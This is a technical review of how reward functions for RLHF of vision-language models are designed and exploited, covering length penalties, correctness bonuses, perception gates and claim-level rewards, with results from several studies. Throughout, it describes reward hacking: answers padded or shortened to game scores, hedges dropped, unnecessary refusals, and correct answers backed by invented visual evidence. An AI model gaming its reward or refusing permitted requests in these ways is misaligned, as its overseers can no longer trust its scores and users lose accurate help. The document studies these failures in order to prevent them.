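The comparison of plain RLHF with Fact-RLHF doesn't isolate the effect of the length penalty, because Fact-RLHF also gave the reward model captions or rationales and added a reward for correct answers. Any of the three changes could account for its better MMHal-Bench and MMBench scores, and one of them could have lowered the scores by less than the others raised them.

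One more run of Fact-RLHF with k set to zero would have shown what the length penalty contributed. Testing every combination of the three changes would take eight runs. The paper also gives no average answer lengths, so it doesn't establish that the penalty made answers shorter.

In the captioning results discussed earlier, LLaVA-RLHF wrote longer captions than a LLaVA model trained without RLHF, even though training had penalized detailed descriptions most heavily. Without the penalty, the captions PPO produced might have been even longer.

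### Removing the bias from the reward model

Instead of penalizing length during PPO, a developer can try to stop the reward model from favoring longer answers. Zang and colleagues did this by applying the length filter to their reward model's training pairs, and they trained IXC-2.5-Chat with PPO both with and without the filter. The table also gives results for the model before PPO and for a method that samples four answers from the model trained with the filter and keeps the one its reward model scores highest. The token counts come from WildVision.

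| Model | Average tokens | WildVision | MIA | MM-MT | MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | – | 37.5 | 80.4 | 3.85 | 45.8 |
| PPO, no length filter | 361 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 5.86 | 56.6 |
| PPO, length filter | 274 | 74.6 | 84.0 | 5.70 | 54.8 |
| PPO, length filter, best of four | 283 | 77.7 | 87.3 | 6.03 | 56.3 |

Without the filter, answers were 32% longer and scored higher on all four benchmarks, but Zang and colleagues kept the filter because they distrusted the judges' preference for longer answers.

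The filtered model kept most of the improvement from PPO, including 96% of the gain on WildVision and 83% on MM-Vet v2. It kept only 55% on MIA, which tests instruction following, so some of the extra text may have been useful. Longer answers aren't necessary for high scores, since best-of-four sampling matched or beat the unfiltered model on three benchmarks with 78 fewer tokens per answer, though it required generating four answers each time.

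None of these benchmarks measures hallucination separately, so the experiment shows that the filter controls length but not that it makes answers more accurate. The filter is also one-sided, removing pairs in which a much longer answer won but apparently keeping pairs in which a much shorter answer won. Too much of this filtering could teach the reward model to favor short answers, as seems to have happened with some of the text reward models Fein and colleagues tested.

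For text-only models, *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a reward model with two outputs. One output absorbs the influence of length, and reinforcement learning uses only the other. This keeps all the comparisons, including those in which a long answer was better.

### Scaling the reward by length

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue against subtracting any length penalty from the reward. Subtraction lets the policy earn reward by either improving its answers or shortening them, and shortening them is usually easier. In their text-only GRPO experiments, every subtracted penalty they tried made answers shrink rapidly and worsened task performance.

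Their method, GR3, multiplies the reward instead:

adjusted reward = R / (1 + α · n / n̄)

Here n̄ is the average length of the answers sampled for the same prompt, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.33, cutting an answer from average length to half that length raises its adjusted reward by about 0.10 if the answer is good (R = 0.9), but by only 0.01 if it is bad (R = 0.1).

The table gives the results for chat. The judge on Arena-Hard-Auto made no correction for length, while the AlpacaEval score did.

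| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

For the smaller model, ordinary GRPO looked like a large success on the uncorrected benchmark but a failure on the corrected one. GR3 did better than GRPO on both, and its answers stayed close to their original length.

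To choose α, Li and colleagues consider an answer with the highest reward in its group and average length. The penalty should not make training discourage such an answer, so its adjusted reward must be at least the group's average. In a short trial at the start of training, they look for the largest α that meets this condition in nearly all groups, for instance 99.9%.

One obstacle to using GR3 with a reward model like LLaVA-RLHF's is that raw scores can be negative. Dividing a score of −2 by 1.33 raises it to −1.5, so a longer bad answer would get a better score. Li and colleagues avoid this by converting the score into a number between 0 and 1, based on how far the answer beats a reference answer.

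The other obstacle is that their penalty strengths (α) may not carry over to PPO. They used 0.33 for mathematics and only 0.00133 for chat, where doubling the length of an average answer reduces its reward by 0.13%. Such a tiny penalty probably works because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group. When several answers to a prompt get almost the same reward, this division magnifies any small difference between them, including one caused by length. PPO with batch-wide normalization doesn't magnify differences within a single prompt in this way.

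The same feature of GRPO may partly explain why subtracted penalties failed. If four answers with equal rewards are 90, 100, 100 and 110 tokens long, the shortest gets an advantage of +1.4 and the longest −1.4, however small the length penalty. Subtracting a penalty may be safer in PPO, so these experiments are not strong evidence against Sun and colleagues' formula.

### Length budgets for individual images

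A fair length depends on what is in the picture. At the LLaVA-RLHF coefficient for detailed descriptions, an accurate 200-token account of a busy street costs 8.9 points, while 50 tokens about a mug on a table cost 2.2. A length budget avoids charging the street description for content that the picture requires:

k · max(0, n − B) / 896

The penalty applies only to tokens beyond the budget B. A developer could set B from the length of a human description of the image or from the number of labeled objects. If B were 20 tokens plus 15 for each object, it would be 50 tokens for a picture of two objects and 200 for a picture of twelve.

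Experiments on text suggest that setting one length limit for every prompt reduces accuracy more on hard problems than on easy ones. Li and colleagues compared GRPO with and without a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens on mathematics problems. The limit lowered accuracy from 41.0% to 32.5% on a hard competition, but only from 87.2% to 86.5% on an easier test. For images, the equivalent of a hard problem is a crowded scene or a page of small print.

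A length budget can also adapt too much. Li and colleagues tested a method that measures each answer's length against the spread of lengths for the same prompt. On easy problems the answers were nearly the same length, so a few extra tokens counted as a large excess. The model began leaving out necessary steps, and its accuracy on the easier test fell to 76.0% with a weak penalty and 60.5% with a stronger one.

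Image budgets have their own weaknesses. The penalty does not apply to text within the budget, so the policy can fill the unused part with generic remarks. Object labels also leave out much of what a good answer might mention, such as printed text, colors and positions.

Length limits can be more exact in object detection, where the answer is a list of boxes around objects and the correct number of boxes is known. *VLM-R1* (2025), a project that trains vision-language models with GRPO, found that a standard detection score encouraged the policy to output many unnecessary boxes. Its odLength reward multiplies the detection score by the correct number of boxes divided by the number predicted, up to a maximum of 1. If an image has four objects and the policy outputs ten boxes, the reward is 40% of the detection score. This penalizes extra claims rather than extra words, but claims are harder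 to count in ordinary prose.

### When shorter answers become less reliable

Removing one bias may lead the policy to exploit another, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call reward bias substitution in their paper *Reward Bias Substitution*. If a reward model favors both long answers and confident ones, a length penalty makes confidence the easier way to raise the score. Dropping hedges makes an answer both shorter and more confident.

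They tested this by training a text-only model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO against a learned reward model with 8 billion parameters. From the score of each answer they subtracted

λ · n / 100

with λ at 0, 4 or 8. They trained four models at each setting for 600 steps, changing only the random seed, and then tested them on new questions. TriviaQA asks factual questions that require a written answer, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test. For TriviaQA, the model also had to state the probability that its answer was correct.

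| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With no penalty (λ = 0), confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed about where they had been before training. With the strongest penalty, answers were 17% shorter than with none, stated confidence was 4 points higher, and TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower. Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. The comparison with λ = 0 is the most convincing part of the design because it shows that the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused the damage.

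Confidence may not have been the main problem. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the trained policies came to rely more on confidence for their reward or declined to answer more often.

The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. The 95% interval at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and most of the changes at λ = 4 could be due to chance. The study used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Its penalties of 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens look comparable to LLaVA-RLHF's 4.46 for descriptions, but the two reward models may score on different scales.

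A simplified example from their proof shows when substitution should happen. Suppose the features of the SFT model's answers follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. At the optimum, changing the reward for length then shifts any other feature by

change in feature = slope × change in length

where the slope comes from a regression of that feature on length across the SFT model's answers to a prompt. If answers that are 10 tokens shorter tend to be 1 point more confident, a penalty that removes 40 tokens raises confidence by 4 points. If shorter answers also mention less of the image, coverage falls too. Real answers won't follow this exactly, but a developer can estimate the slopes from samples before training and see which features a length penalty is likely to move.

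Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from substitution. The outcome depends on which features occur together in the initial model's answers, and the same corrected reward model can help one policy and harm another. They surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found none that measured enough features of the trained policy to rule out substitution.

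A length correction can pass the usual check, the correlation between reward and length across all answers, and still fail among answers to the same question. One experiment tested a published correction on five text reward models. The method estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts the trend. Across all answers, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but among answers to the same question it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. PPO works on answers to given prompts, so the correlation within each question is the one to check.

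Other evidence suggests that the substitute need not be confidence. Lamparth and colleagues describe an earlier test of PPO with a length penalty on three text-only models. Answer quality still declined late in training, and the remaining reward hacking consisted of overcautious refusals. An independent audit found that the reward model used in their own experiment gave higher scores to rewritten answers with invented supporting details, even when the rewrites weren't longer than the originals. A policy could exploit that bias by including invented details in shorter answers.

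### How to test for substitution with images

Neither the GRPO experiment nor the PPO test used images. A vision-language version would start several PPO runs from the same SFT model, with the same reward model and prompts, and vary only k. It would need several runs with k = 0, and probably more than four runs per setting, since four were too few to determine what happened at λ = 4.

The sharp and blurred shop signs proposed earlier for testing a reward model can also be used to measure the policy's confidence. If the penalty causes substitution, the policy should more often name the shop on a blurred sign without hedging as the penalty grows, while runs without a penalty should stay near the SFT model's rate. Counting refusals on the sharp signs would show whether the policy had become too cautious.

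The test should also include open questions with known answers, such as the name on a readable sign or the number of people in a room. In the text experiment, multiple-choice accuracy stayed level while written answers got much worse. MMBench and POPE don't use written answers, so their scores might not have shown a similar decline in LLaVA-RLHF. MMHal-Bench does use them, but a model can score higher on it by becoming more evasive.

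Evaluations also need to compare hallucinated claims at matched lengths. If a 60-token answer from the penalized policy contains more hallucinations than one of the same length from the unpenalized policy, the penalty has made the text denser but not more truthful.

### Choosing a coefficient

The padding test described earlier gives a starting value for the penalty. If, for example, adding 100 tokens of repetition to an answer raises its score by 0.4 points, deducting 0.4 points per 100 tokens cancels that bias. In LLaVA-RLHF's formula, this corresponds to a k of about −3.6. If padding lowers the score, the reward model already penalizes length, and a further penalty needs some other justification.

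One justification for penalizing length is that the reward model fails to detect some inventions. In the running example, undetected inventions do an expected harm of p · (1 − d) · c, or 0.1 points, per 20-token sentence, which is 0.5 points per 100 tokens. Adding this to the 0.4 for padding gives a k of about −8, close to the −10 that Sun and colleagues chose for general questions. The match is a coincidence because the inputs are made up, but the calculation shows what a developer must believe about the reward model to defend a coefficient of that size.

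The final choice requires trying several values, including zero. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing training settings by the trade-off between judged quality and length, because a single score can favor whichever setting produces the longest answers. For images, the comparison should also cover accuracy and confidence. Suppose the runs give these results:

| k | Average tokens | Hallucinated claims | Coverage | Blurred signs named without a hedge |
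|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 15% | 58% | 40% |
| −5 | 120 | 12% | 57% | 41% |
| −10 | 95 | 11% | 55% | 48% |
| −20 | 60 | 10% | 44% | 63% |

The strongest penalty gives the lowest hallucination rate per claim, but it cuts coverage by a quarter and makes unhedged guesses much more common. A k of −5 is the best choice here because it brings most of the improvement in accuracy and leaves coverage and the rate of unhedged guesses almost unchanged.

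The total reward can hide an excessive length penalty during training. Suppose the average answer to a general question shrinks from 150 to 80 tokens while the reward model's own score falls from 1.2 to 0.9. At a k of −10, the shorter answers reduce the length penalty by 0.78 points, so the total rises by 0.48 despite the lower score. Hugging Face's PPO trainer logs the average score separately from the KL deduction, but a developer who builds the length penalty into the score will see only their sum, so the raw score and the length penalty need to be plotted separately.

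Other warning signs are answers that get equally short for simple and crowded pictures, missing hedges, and a growing share of refusals. If a penalized run is less accurate than the run without a penalty, Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating it with weaker penalties. If one of these runs is more accurate than the run without a penalty, the original coefficient was too large. If none is, the extra text contained useful information, and the developer should remove the penalty rather than keep tuning it.

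## Rewarding correct answers

Some questions about images have known answers, so a program can check the policy's answer without a reward model. Fact-RLHF adds this kind of check. Unlike a length penalty, the check depends on whether the answer is right, but it covers only the part that the program can match against the known answer.

### The rule in LLaVA-RLHF

Sun and colleagues add 2 points to the reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or irrelevant one. They call this a correctness penalty, although it is a bonus. It applies only to yes/no and multiple-choice questions, which make up less than a third of the training prompts.

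The two-point reward for a correct answer is large on the reward model's scale. A wrong answer can outscore a correct one of the same length only if the reward model gives it more than an 88% chance of winning the comparison. On the general length scale, two points offset the penalty for about 179 tokens, so reasoning before answering can make up for its added length. For example, if 18 extra tokens raise the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, they add 0.2 points on average, which offsets their length penalty of 0.2.

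The rule also rewards guessing. "I can't tell" presumably counts as irrelevant and earns nothing, while a coin flip on a yes/no question earns an average of 1 point and a random choice among four options earns 0.5. A developer could change this by deducting c points for a wrong answer and leaving an admission of uncertainty at zero. An answer with probability p of being right then earns

2p − c(1 − p)

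which is positive only if p is above c/(2 + c). With c at 2, the policy gains by answering when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with c at 6 the threshold is 75%. If c is too high, the policy will decline questions that it could usually answer correctly.

### Why the rule misses invented details

An open question, such as a request to describe a photograph, has no single answer to match, so its reward comes entirely from the learned reward model. The rule that rewards correct answers therefore doesn't cover the long answers in which LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated most often.

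On a yes/no question, the rule checks only whether the "yes" or "no" is correct. Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a bare floor and the question is whether there is a dog. "Yes" and "Yes, a brown dog is asleep on a red rug" both earn the same 2-point bonus, so only the reward model and the length penalty can discourage the vision-language model from inventing the rug.

PPO may even reinforce the invented rug, because the bonus can give the tokens describing it a positive advantage along with "Yes".

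The rule could still help indirectly if learning to answer short questions correctly improves how the policy reads images in general. As with the length penalty, the published comparison can't isolate this effect.

### A test of automated rewards

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several automated rewards on one task. They trained four sizes of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. The main comparison used GRPO, and a separate stress test added two related algorithms, RLOO and DAPO. None of the experiments used PPO.

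In the main task, the policy receives an image and a request and should help if the request is harmless or refuse if it is risky. The basic training set had 415 benign and 234 risky prompts, and the test set had 320 prompts. The simplest reward, called outcome-only, depends on the prompt's risk label and on whether the answer contains a refusal phrase:

| Prompt | Refusal | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|
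| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |

Yao and colleagues deliberately made this reward favor refusal. The policy doesn't receive the label, so it has to estimate the risk. If it assigns probability q to a prompt being risky, refusing scores 9q − 3 points more than answering, so refusal is better whenever q is above one third. In the training set, 36% of prompts were risky, so a policy that couldn't tell risky prompts from benign ones would do best by refusing everything.

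A length penalty of 0.01 points per word makes refusal even more attractive. If a refusal takes 10 words and a helpful answer takes 100, the refusal loses 0.9 fewer points, and the threshold for q falls to 23%.

The answer-aware reward halves a revised set of these scores and adds a term for overlap with a reference answer:

3 × √(share of the reference's words that appear in the answer)

An answer containing a quarter of the reference answer's words gets 1.5 of the possible 3 points. Refusing a benign request loses points because a refusal shares few words with a helpful reference. But the overlap term doesn't check whether the answer is correct, so "the knife is left of the plate" gets the same credit as "the plate is left of the knife."

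The evidence-aware reward adds a check against a list of about 19 objects, attributes and actions that another model extracted from each image. The check awards points for mentioning listed items and deducts points for content words found in neither the list nor the reference. The policy can satisfy this check by naming listed objects while inventing how they relate. The check also penalizes true details that are missing from both the list and the reference.

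### How the study counts hacking

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the trained policies' answers. It received the image, the request, the risk label and the reference answer. Its instructions defined hacking as an unnecessary refusal, a generic or irrelevant answer, a short template, or an answer that looks safe but fails the task. This definition did not include invented visual details, so the results provide little direct evidence about hallucination.

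The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained policy's answers that the judge marks as hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, counted only among answers that earn a higher training reward than the SFT model's answer to the same prompt. For example, if 30 of 100 answers are hacks, and 20 of those hacks are among the 40 answers that earned more reward than the SFT model's, the first rate is 30% and the second is 50%.

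Yao and colleagues found that the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the overall hacking rate for the 2B and 32B models, with both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward. They conclude that reinforcement learning created failures. The comparison shows that hacks were overrepresented among the answers that gained reward, but the formula doesn't exclude cases where the SFT model's answer was already a hack. If training shortens an unnecessary refusal from 30 words to 10, the reward rises by 0.2 points and the refusal counts as newly rewarded, even though the SFT model also refused. Counting only new failures would also require that the judge accepted the SFT model's answer.

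The judge's scores for both models' answers are better evidence of damage. Training with the outcome-only reward lowered the average score, on a scale from 0 to 10, by 0.98 points for the 2B model and 0.64 for the 32B model. For the 32B model, 54.9% of the answers got worse.

### Larger models and better rewards

The table gives the reward hacking rate on the benign and risky prompts.

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Answer-aware plus keyword evidence |
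|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, but with the outcome-only reward the hacking rate barely fell between 8B and 32B. A better reward could make up for a large difference in size, since the 4B model trained with the answer-aware reward hacked less than the 32B model trained with the outcome-only one.

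With the answer-aware reward, the judge's average score rose at every model size, by 0.21, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.22 points from the smallest model to the largest. Still, the share of individual answers that got worse ranged from 26.4% at 32B to 41.7% at 8B. Some of these declines may reflect noise in the judge's scores.

Yao and colleagues then added prompts of uncertain risk to both the training and test sets. For the 2B model, the hacking rate rose to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward, 30.6% with the answer-aware reward and 36.7% with keyword evidence. The outcome-only rate rose because refusing an ambiguous prompt earned 1.5 points more than answering it, whatever the image showed. The reference answers to these prompts gave help with a brief safety note.

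Adding keyword evidence made hacking more common at all four sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points, or roughly 7 to 11 answers out of 320. Any one of these increases could be due to chance, but hacking increased every time. At the least, there is no sign that the extra visual information helped.

### Format and evidence on charts

In a second task, the policies answered questions about charts. When the reward depended only on the answer's format, it rose 4.7-fold during training while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold, so judging the run by reward alone would have greatly overestimated its success.

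The researchers also replaced the keyword check with Qwen3-VL-235B, which judged whether each answer's main claims were grounded in the chart. It added 1 point to the reward for a grounded answer and 0.25 for a partly grounded one, and deducted 1 for an ungrounded one. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% with the answer-aware reward to 8.5% with this addition.

Yao and colleagues attribute the opposite results of the two evidence checks to the reliability of the verifier. That is plausible, but they tested keywords on the safety task and the model judge on charts, so the task differed as well as the verifier. Running both verifiers on both tasks would separate the effect of the verifier from that of the task. On charts, the same model supplied the reward during training and judged the results afterwards, so the evaluation would also miss any kind of error that the reward missed.

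For someone training a model like LLaVA-RLHF, the safest conclusion is that a reward using a reference answer is harder to exploit than one that checks only the form of the response. The size of the benefit may differ in their setting, because the outcome-only reward was built to be exploited and all the models came from one family.

### The algorithm stress test

To compare algorithms, Yao and colleagues used an even more exploitable reward. One exact refusal phrase earned 5 points, other answers containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and everything else lost 1. Answers longer than 15 words lost more. The best policy answers every prompt with that exact phrase.

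| Algorithm | Reward hacking rate at 2B, 4B and 8B |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% across the three sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% across the three sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2%, 48.5% and 45.5% |

RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose one of eight answers uses the 5-point phrase and the other seven earn −1. Basic RLOO gives the answer with the phrase an advantage of 6. GRPO gives it 2.65, and would do so even if the phrase earned 500 points. This fits Yao and colleagues' explanation that GRPO dilutes extreme rewards.

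Dilution may only delay the hacking, however. All three methods trained for two passes over the data, but RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. Comparing the policies at equal reward would show whether GRPO reduces the hacking or only delays it. The setup also included the KL penalty in the reward for RLOO, unlike for the other two methods.

DAPO is a variant of GRPO that can set separate clipping limits for raising and lowering a token's probability. Yao and colleagues credit this feature for DAPO's improvement with size, but they list only one limit, 0.2, in their settings.

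It is also hard to judge severity from the hacking rates. Refusing a risky request doesn't count as a hack, so even a policy that refuses everything can't reach 100%, and RLOO's 67–68% may already be close to total collapse. The test didn't include a 32B model or PPO, and its reward had little in common with a learned preference score, so it gives no reason to replace PPO with GRPO in a LLaVA-RLHF-style run.

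### Right answers backed by fabricated evidence

A correctness reward gives a sound explanation and an invented one the same score if they reach the same answer. *Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from geometry. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reasoned about a right triangle that isn't in the figure and still gave the correct answer. After GRPO training with a reward for correct answers and proper format, the model got the same problem right while citing a line that doesn't exist.

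Xiao and colleagues also checked whether such training changed how accurately models read images. They tested two models on 50 problems each, before and after training, and found no significant difference in perception (p = 0.22 and 0.69). But each model's two versions differed on only six problems, so the test could have reached significance only if all six had gone the same way. It couldn't have detected a moderate change in either direction.

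*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) sorts a model's mistakes on a mathematics benchmark into reasoning errors and perception errors. Training with GRPO substantially reduced the reasoning errors but left the perception errors almost unchanged.

Explanations can also get worse while answers improve. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about spatial relations. Over 1,000 steps, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of answers that contradicted the model's reasoning rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one case, the reasoning supported "lamp" but the final answer was "box". By the end of training, more than a quarter of the reasoning's statements about the image were inaccurate.

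A model's reasoning can agree with its answer without either matching the image, because the model can invent an explanation that fits. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) restored agreement between reasoning and answers with an additional reward. When they combined the reward with training on misleading captions, training sometimes became unstable and risked collapsing into shortcuts.

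### Questions that don't need the image

A policy can earn the correctness reward on some questions without using the image. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with GRPO and tested it with the real images. Training with real images raised accuracy by 23.8 percentage points, and training with a gray rectangle in place of every image raised it by 12.5 points, about half as much. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training with gray images produced 78% of the gain from training with real ones.

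More training with real images didn't fix this. In two runs of 400 steps, the 3B model's accuracy on the geometry benchmark rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but its accuracy at finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate fell from 45.5% to about 41%. These runs also trained the vision encoder, which the shorter runs had left frozen.

Ye and colleagues got much better results by changing the questions but not the type of reward. They generated plots with labeled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Each plot had a near-duplicate with one fact changed, and usually a different answer, so the model couldn't work out the answer from the wording alone. After 100 steps, a 7B model's accuracy on new, more crowded plots had risen from 42.5% to 87.5%. In a 30-step comparison, training on gray images produced almost none of the improvement.

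A developer can screen training questions by having the SFT model answer each one several times with the image and several times without it. For a whole set of questions, Ye and colleagues calculate

(accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

If the SFT model answers 60% of a set of yes/no questions correctly without images and 85% with them, the simple ratio is 71%. Subtracting the 50% expected from guessing from both accuracies lowers the ratio to 29%. By the simple ratio, two benchmarks were almost equally easy to answer without images (83% and 85%), but their corrected ratios were 27% and 66%.

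Removing questions that the model can answer without seeing the image would make LLaVA-RLHF's correctness reward depend more on the image. However, the policy could still add invented details to correct answers. For example, it could answer a question about a dog correctly and also mention a rug that isn't in the image.

### Gating the reward on perception

A perception gate reduces or withholds the learning signal from a correct answer unless the model also passes a test of what it sees in the image. Zhang and colleagues' method, PEARL, is the best-known version. For each training problem, GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of simple questions with known answers, such as the length marked on a line. The model being trained answers the checklist five times, and PEARL calculates the average share of correct answers, P.

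If P is zero, PEARL skips the main problem. Otherwise the policy attempts the problem several times, and PEARL multiplies each attempt's advantage by

min(P, 0.5)

The gate is lenient, since with four checklist questions and five attempts, one correct answer out of 20 is enough to pass, though the update is then a twentieth of its normal size. A policy that gets half the checklist right receives the same weight as one that gets all of it right.

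PEARL also rewards correct checklist answers directly, and this reward accounts for more of its benefit than the gate does. The table shows a 7B model's average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks as Zhang and colleagues added each part.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.2% |
| Plus reward for the checklist | 45.8% |
| Plus a filter for uninformative examples, without the KL penalty | 46.7% |
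| Plus the gate and weighting | 47.9% |

The gate and weighting added 1.2 of the 3.7 points. They raised scores on five of the six benchmarks but lowered the LogicVista score from 54.0% to 51.9%. Zhang and colleagues also report fewer perception errors with the full method than with GRPO, but they don't measure the hallucination rate of open descriptions.

PEARL can't distinguish a sound explanation from a fabricated one for the same problem, because P is an average for the problem and every attempt gets the same weight. If two attempts reach the correct answer, one by reading the diagram accurately and the other by inventing a triangle, both receive the same positive advantage. The gate reduces learning from images that the model reads poorly, but it doesn't check the evidence stated in an answer. Yao and colleagues recommend gates of this kind for visual evidence but didn't test one.

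The quality of the checklist also matters. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (Cho, Park and Park, 2026) points out that existing checklists include questions that the model can answer from the text alone or that are irrelevant to the problem. Cho, Park and Park removed these questions and used the checklist score to train only the vision encoder, while using the final answer to train the rest of the model. With a 7B model, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 44.0%, compared with 42.0% for GRPO. They couldn't compare against PEARL because its training code was unavailable, and they too measured accuracy, not hallucination in open answers.

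*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) describes a check that does use the policy's description of the image. A text-only model reads the description and decides whether it contains enough information to work out the known answer. Its decisions matched the majority view of three people in 86.3% of 979 cases. However, a description can contain enough information without being true. A policy that guesses there are three people in a room can write "three people in red hats", and the description will pass if three is the right number, even if nobody is wearing a red hat.

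Another option is to test each answer's explanation and combine the result with correctness. Kancheti and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, testing how consistent the reasoning was and how well it matched the image.

| Reward | Accuracy | Answers contradicting the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Explanation scores multiplied in, as a gate | 63.5% | 19.6% |
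| Explanation scores added | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Explanation scores as constraints | 67.2% | 1.7% |

The gate had the lowest accuracy and removed little of the inconsistency. One likely reason is that a correct answer with contradictory reasoning earns no more credit for correctness than a wrong one, which weakens the training signal for correct answers.

The constraint method gives each explanation score its own weight, λ, and adjusts it after every batch:

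λ ← λ + η(target − batch average)

Here η sets the size of the adjustment, and λ stays between zero and a fixed maximum. If consistency falls below its 95% target, its weight rises until the policy improves. The method scores consistency and the accuracy of visual statements only on correct answers, because otherwise the policy could meet the targets with coherent but wrong answers. The average share of accurate visual statements rose from 72.7% to 86.0%. One model supplied the rewards and a different one judged the results, which makes this improvement more convincing than a score from the training judge.

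All of these gates and constraints were used with GRPO or a close variant, mostly on mathematical or spatial questions with known answers. In a PPO run with LLaVA-RLHF's rule, a developer can measure the problem directly by having people check the answers that the rule marks correct for other details that don't match the image. Suppose accuracy rises from 70% to 80% during training, while the share of correct answers with an invented detail rises from 20% to 35%. The correctness reward goes up, but the share of all answers that are both correct and free of invented details falls from 56% to 52%.

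## Scoring individual claims for accuracy and coverage

An answer can be scored by splitting it into small claims and checking each one against the image. "Yes, a brown dog is asleep on a red rug" makes about six claims: there is a dog, it is brown, it is asleep, there is a rug, the rug is red, and the dog is on the rug. If the image shows a brown dog asleep on a bare floor, three of the six are true, so precision is 50%. A rule that checks only the "Yes" would give this answer full credit despite the invented rug.

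Rewarding precision alone favors saying very little, since "There is a dog" scores 100% for any image with a dog in it. Most claim-based rewards therefore add a term for how much of the image's content the response covers. How well this works depends on what counts as a claim, who checks it, and how heavily the reward penalizes a missing detail compared with a false one.

### PPO with two reward models

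*Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng et al., 2025) introduces FeedQuill, which combines PPO with learned reward models, as LLaVA-RLHF does. A vision-language model writes several captions for each image, a language model splits them into claims, and several other vision-language models give a yes-or-no verdict on each claim. No human annotators compare the captions.

These verdicts produce two sets of comparison pairs. In one set, the preferred caption has the larger share of correct claims (c_p). In the other, it has the larger number of claims (c_r), which the researchers use as a measure of richness. Each set trains its own reward model with the usual pairwise loss, and PPO maximizes

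r = c_p + α · c_r

with α at 0.5. Here c_p and c_r stand for the two reward models' scores, not the share and the count themselves. Nothing checks individual claims during PPO. The reward models read a whole caption and predict how it would have compared, so the policy can still exploit their mistakes.

The researchers tested each reward separately on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. Their own test, DeCapBench, combines precision and coverage over 400 images that have detailed human descriptions.

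| Reward | LLaVA-Bench, 7B | DeCapBench, 7B | LLaVA-Bench, 13B | DeCapBench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.3 | 24.50 | 72.8 | 25.55 |
| Precision only | 67.3 | 25.21 | 74.3 | 26.23 |
| Richness only | 46.2 | 10.03 | 56.9 | 15.11 |
| Both | 76.0 | 34.52 | 78.3 | 37.73 |

Rewarding precision alone barely helped, and rewarding richness alone did serious damage. Using both rewards raised both scores by about 10 points for the 7B model. This may be because the precision reward discourages careless claims, while the richness reward keeps the policy from avoiding errors by writing less.

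PPO can evidently reduce object hallucination when the reward measures it. Training with both rewards reduced the share of the 7B model's captions that contained a hallucinated object from 47.8% to 5.1%, and the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated from 25.3% to 2.6%. Accuracy on MMBench rose from 64.8% to 66.3%, whereas plain RLHF had lowered it in LLaVA-RLHF.

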